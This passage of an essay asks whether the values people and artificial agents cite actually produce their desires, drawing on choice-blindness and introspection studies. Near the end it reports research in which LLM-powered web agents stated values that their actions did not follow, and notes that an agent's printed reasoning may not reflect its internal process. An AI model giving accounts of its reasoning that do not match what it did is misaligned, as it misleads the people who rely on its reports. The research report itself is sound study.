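| A desire justified by default | Yes, by finding something that defeats it | Yes |
| A coherent set of desires | Yes, for any lack of unity | Yes, unless all rational people would converge |
| A well-specified end | Yes, and further deliberation may revise it | Yes, if coherence is the only test |
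| Korsgaard's endorsement | Yes, if it wouldn't survive further reflection | About roles, but not about the value of humanity |
| Happiness and the moral law, as Pendlebury reads Kant | No, though people can criticise the ends they include in happiness | About those ends, but not about the moral law |
| Situation-liking | Yes, if it depends on false or missing beliefs | Yes |

The Humean is right that the traveller always relies on something he didn't reach by reasoning, whether that is the desires he began with, the kind of will he has or what he happens to enjoy. But on any of these views, his valuing friendship is still open to criticism. His friend could argue that it conflicts with his other aims, that he has misunderstood what friendship involves or that he wouldn't enjoy it if he knew the truth. She could make none of these objections if she could only ask whether friendship was on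 his list of values.

It also matters what people could disagree about when none of them has reasoned badly. If the traveller and the hermit have both reasoned well, there may be nothing wrong with their living differently. It is much harder to accept that Caligula has reasoned as well as his victims. Default justification, coherence and situation-liking all allow that he could have, if he started with certain desires or feelings. Korsgaard, Kant and, in his later work, Smith rule this out by arguing that any rational agent must care about other people. If those arguments fail, the traveller needs a claim about worth to explain why his value is better than Caligula's.

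## Whether the values an agent cites produced its desire

Even if friendship is worth valuing, it may not be why the traveller in Liverpool wants to catch the 1.30 train. Perhaps he dreads another wet weekend at home and thinks of his friend only when someone asks why he is going. If he then says he is going for friendship's sake, he is wrong about where his desire came from, but he has still given a good reason to go.

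In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson observed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Similarly, friendship can be a normative reason for the traveller's desire without being his motivating reason.

A value can justify a desire it didn't cause because the derivation doesn't depend on the desire's history. If someone guesses the answer to a sum and then works it out on paper, the working supports her answer even though she had the answer first. Similarly, if friendship is worth valuing and the train will get the traveller to his friend in time, those facts favour wanting to catch it, whatever first made him want to. Dietrich and List would call his preference justifiable but not justified, because he doesn't hold it for the reasons that support it. That could change, since a value can come to sustain a desire it didn't start. Once he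 has thought of his friend, he may go on wanting to make the trip for his friend's sake.

A desire's history matters more when we want to explain the desire or predict what will happen to it. If friendship produced the traveller's desire to take the train, he will probably lose interest when he hears that his friend has already left, but if he just wants to get away from the rain, he will still want to go. Pointing out that a telephone call would serve friendship equally well is a good objection to his derivation, but it may not change what he wants. We can therefore test whether a value produced a desire by changing the value or the circumstances and seeing whether the desire changes too.

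### Four pairs of stockings

Psychologists have used a similar method to test people's explanations of their choices. They vary something that might affect a choice and then ask people why they chose as they did.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known study of this kind. Interviewers in a store, supposedly conducting a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

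Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. They saw it again in a study of 378 people and four different nightgowns. They weren't sure why it occurs, but suggested that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing.

They thought that people explain their choices using general ideas about what causes what, not by observing the causes in their own minds. Another of their studies supports this more directly. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.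 Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. The readers' explanations of their reactions were no better than guesses by people who hadn't had those reactions.

An agent might explain its desires in the same way. If the agent in the bar knows that it values happiness and that cold drinks make people happier on hot days, it can cite happiness as its reason without having noticed what made it want the lager. This explanation may still be right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports are often accurate when the real cause is the obvious one.

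Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out weaknesses in their own studies. The position of the stockings may have been only one cause among several, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Since they asked for explanations after the choice, they didn't show that people could never notice such influences while choosing.

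*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about the stocking study, argues that many readers have drawn the wrong lesson from it. On this view, introspection is different from reasoning and from looking back afterwards, and it tells us about a process of deciding, not about the psychological causes of that process. A shopper who says she picked the fourth pair because it felt smoother may be correctly reporting what she was going by, even if the stockings felt smoother only because she came to them last.

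That seems a fair defense of introspection. It also suggests that the study is less damaging to explanations that cite values than it first appears. The shoppers may have been looking for quality, as they said, and position may have affected only their beliefs about which pair had it. Nisbett and Wilson also asked which pair was best, not which pair people wanted. Still, a shopper who knows that she wants quality can't explain why she prefers one pair to an identical one.

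### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify when an individual's explanation couldn't be true. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. Some people had two seconds to choose, some had five and some had as long as they liked. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

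The experimenters excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switched trials. People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of these, or 13 per cent. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People with unlimited time noticed more often, but the similarity of the faces made no difference overall.

Those who missed the switch usually had no trouble explaining their supposed choice. Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, including one participant who said she had chosen a solemn-looking woman because the woman was smiling.

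To check whether some people had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it, the experimenters asked increasingly specific questions afterwards, and finally revealed the trick and asked whether anyone had noticed it. Johansson thought these interviews confirmed the effect was real, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described an imaginary experiment of this kind to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a switch. Many were astonished to learn what had happened.

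The same group found similar results with other materials. In an earlier version with men's faces on a computer screen, eighteen people detected 37 per cent of the switches. The researchers tracked their eye movements to check that they looked at the pictures before and after choosing. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to try their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, note that the effect persists when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressures into account, though they cite further work by Johansson and Hall as evidence.

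These experiments show that people can sincerely and fluently cite reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary life, where nobody secretly swaps what we have chosen. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" on which we should suspect ordinary explanations too, because they sound like the mistaken ones, but an accurate report and an honest mistake can easily sound alike. The participants also had misleading evidence, since the face they were holding appeared to be the one they had just picked. Someone choosing between two strangers' faces may have no settled values to report, whereas the traveller has probably thought about friendship before.

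If a woman says that she chose a face for its dark hair, she can be wrong about why she chose it and still like dark hair. After the switch, she would then have a reason to prefer the face she is holding, though not necessarily a better reason than she had for preferring the other.

### When looking for reasons changes the desire

In the studies so far, people explained choices they had already made. Looking for reasons before choosing can change what people want.

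Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. Students who analysed their feelings about courses they might take also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. But there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether analysing reasons led people to make choices that were worse for them. They let people take something home and later asked how they liked it.

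In one experiment, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures of animals. Before rating the posters, 22 of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. Then, while the experimenter was out of the room, each woman chose a poster to keep.

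| | Wrote about their studies and plans | Wrote reasons for liking or disliking the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Average satisfaction later (standard scores) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter telephoned the women and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would sell it for. The women who had written down reasons were less satisfied.

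Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words. It may be hard to say why a Monet is appealing, but easy to say that a haystack is a dull subject. People then adopt the attitude their reasons support, but return to their usual way of looking at pictures once the poster is at home.

If this is right, the reasons people listed helped to produce their desires, rather than being made up afterwards to explain a choice. Yet the women who relied on those reasons did worse by their own later judgement. Tooming assesses a desire by whether fulfilling it would satisfy the person. On that view, reasoning can cause a desire and still support it poorly.

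The sample was small, however, and a switch to humorous posters can't fully explain the results. Among women who chose an art poster, those who had written reasons were also less satisfied on average than those who hadn't. Only one woman who hadn't written reasons chose a humorous poster, so we can't tell how satisfied such people usually are. The study also doesn't show that thinking about reasons is generally a mistake. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. Listing a poster's good and bad points also differs from asking which of one's values it would serve.

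Reflecting on values can change them. In "Values as Truisms" (1998), the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that people hold many of their values as truisms, which nearly everyone around them accepts and so nobody has to defend. When they asked people to analyse their reasons for certain values, the participants changed their ratings of how important those values were. So the traveller could be right that friendship made him want to catch the train, yet have little to say when someone asks why he values it. If he tries to work out an answer, he may come to value friendship more or less than before. This fits Searle's objection to models that start from a ranking of values.

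### Tracing an artificial agent's goals

When an artificial agent derives its desires by explicit rules, as in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, the derivation it can cite also produced the desire. Removing the value from the program would remove the desire, unless another value also supported it. It is harder to tell what produces a goal when a language model does some of the reasoning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent that lives in a simulated home and receives no instructions about what to do. They based its values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In this theory, some values support each other, while others, such as stimulation and security, conflict. They adapted the list to seven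 values suited to living alone and gave each a weight. A language model generates goals meant to promote the heavily weighted values, then criticises and revises them. A conventional planning program works out the actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested five sets of weights from two starting conditions. Another language model scored how well each agent promoted its values, giving this agent an average of 17.1, against 7.6 to 11.9 for four simpler designs. But its inferences about the agents' priorities from their behaviour were no more accurate for this agent than for the others. The best evidence that the values affect the agent's goals comes from changing the weights. As they moved weight from hedonism to stewardship, the agent's gains shifted the same way. This doesn't guarantee that the model's stated reason for any particular goal produced that goal.

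In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found that agents' actions can fail to match stated values. They gave four web agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, tasks such as buying headphones or choosing a café on copies of real websites. The instructions mentioned a value such as tradition, a specific preference such as vegan food, or neither. In 427 usable runs, values and preferences generally steered the agents' choices. But one agent said it would look for a long-established café, then filtered by star rating and took the first result. Agents told to value frugality picked the first discounted headphones even when comparable ones without a discount badge cost less.

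Agents with no assigned value also tended to buy cheap products, so an agent could have made a purchase that fits frugality anyway. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that the reasoning an agent prints may not reflect the process inside the model.

An observer can also attribute desires to an agent without access to its workings. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) did this with agents that cook and deliver soup in a video game. The observer guesses that an agent wants to deliver soup, then calculates how often it does so when holding soup at the counter. One agent never did, which refuted the guess for that agent. A high figure would make the guess useful for predicting the agent's behaviour, but wouldn't show what produced that behaviour. An agent that had learned to deliver soup by trial and error could get the same figure as one that derived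 the goal from a value.
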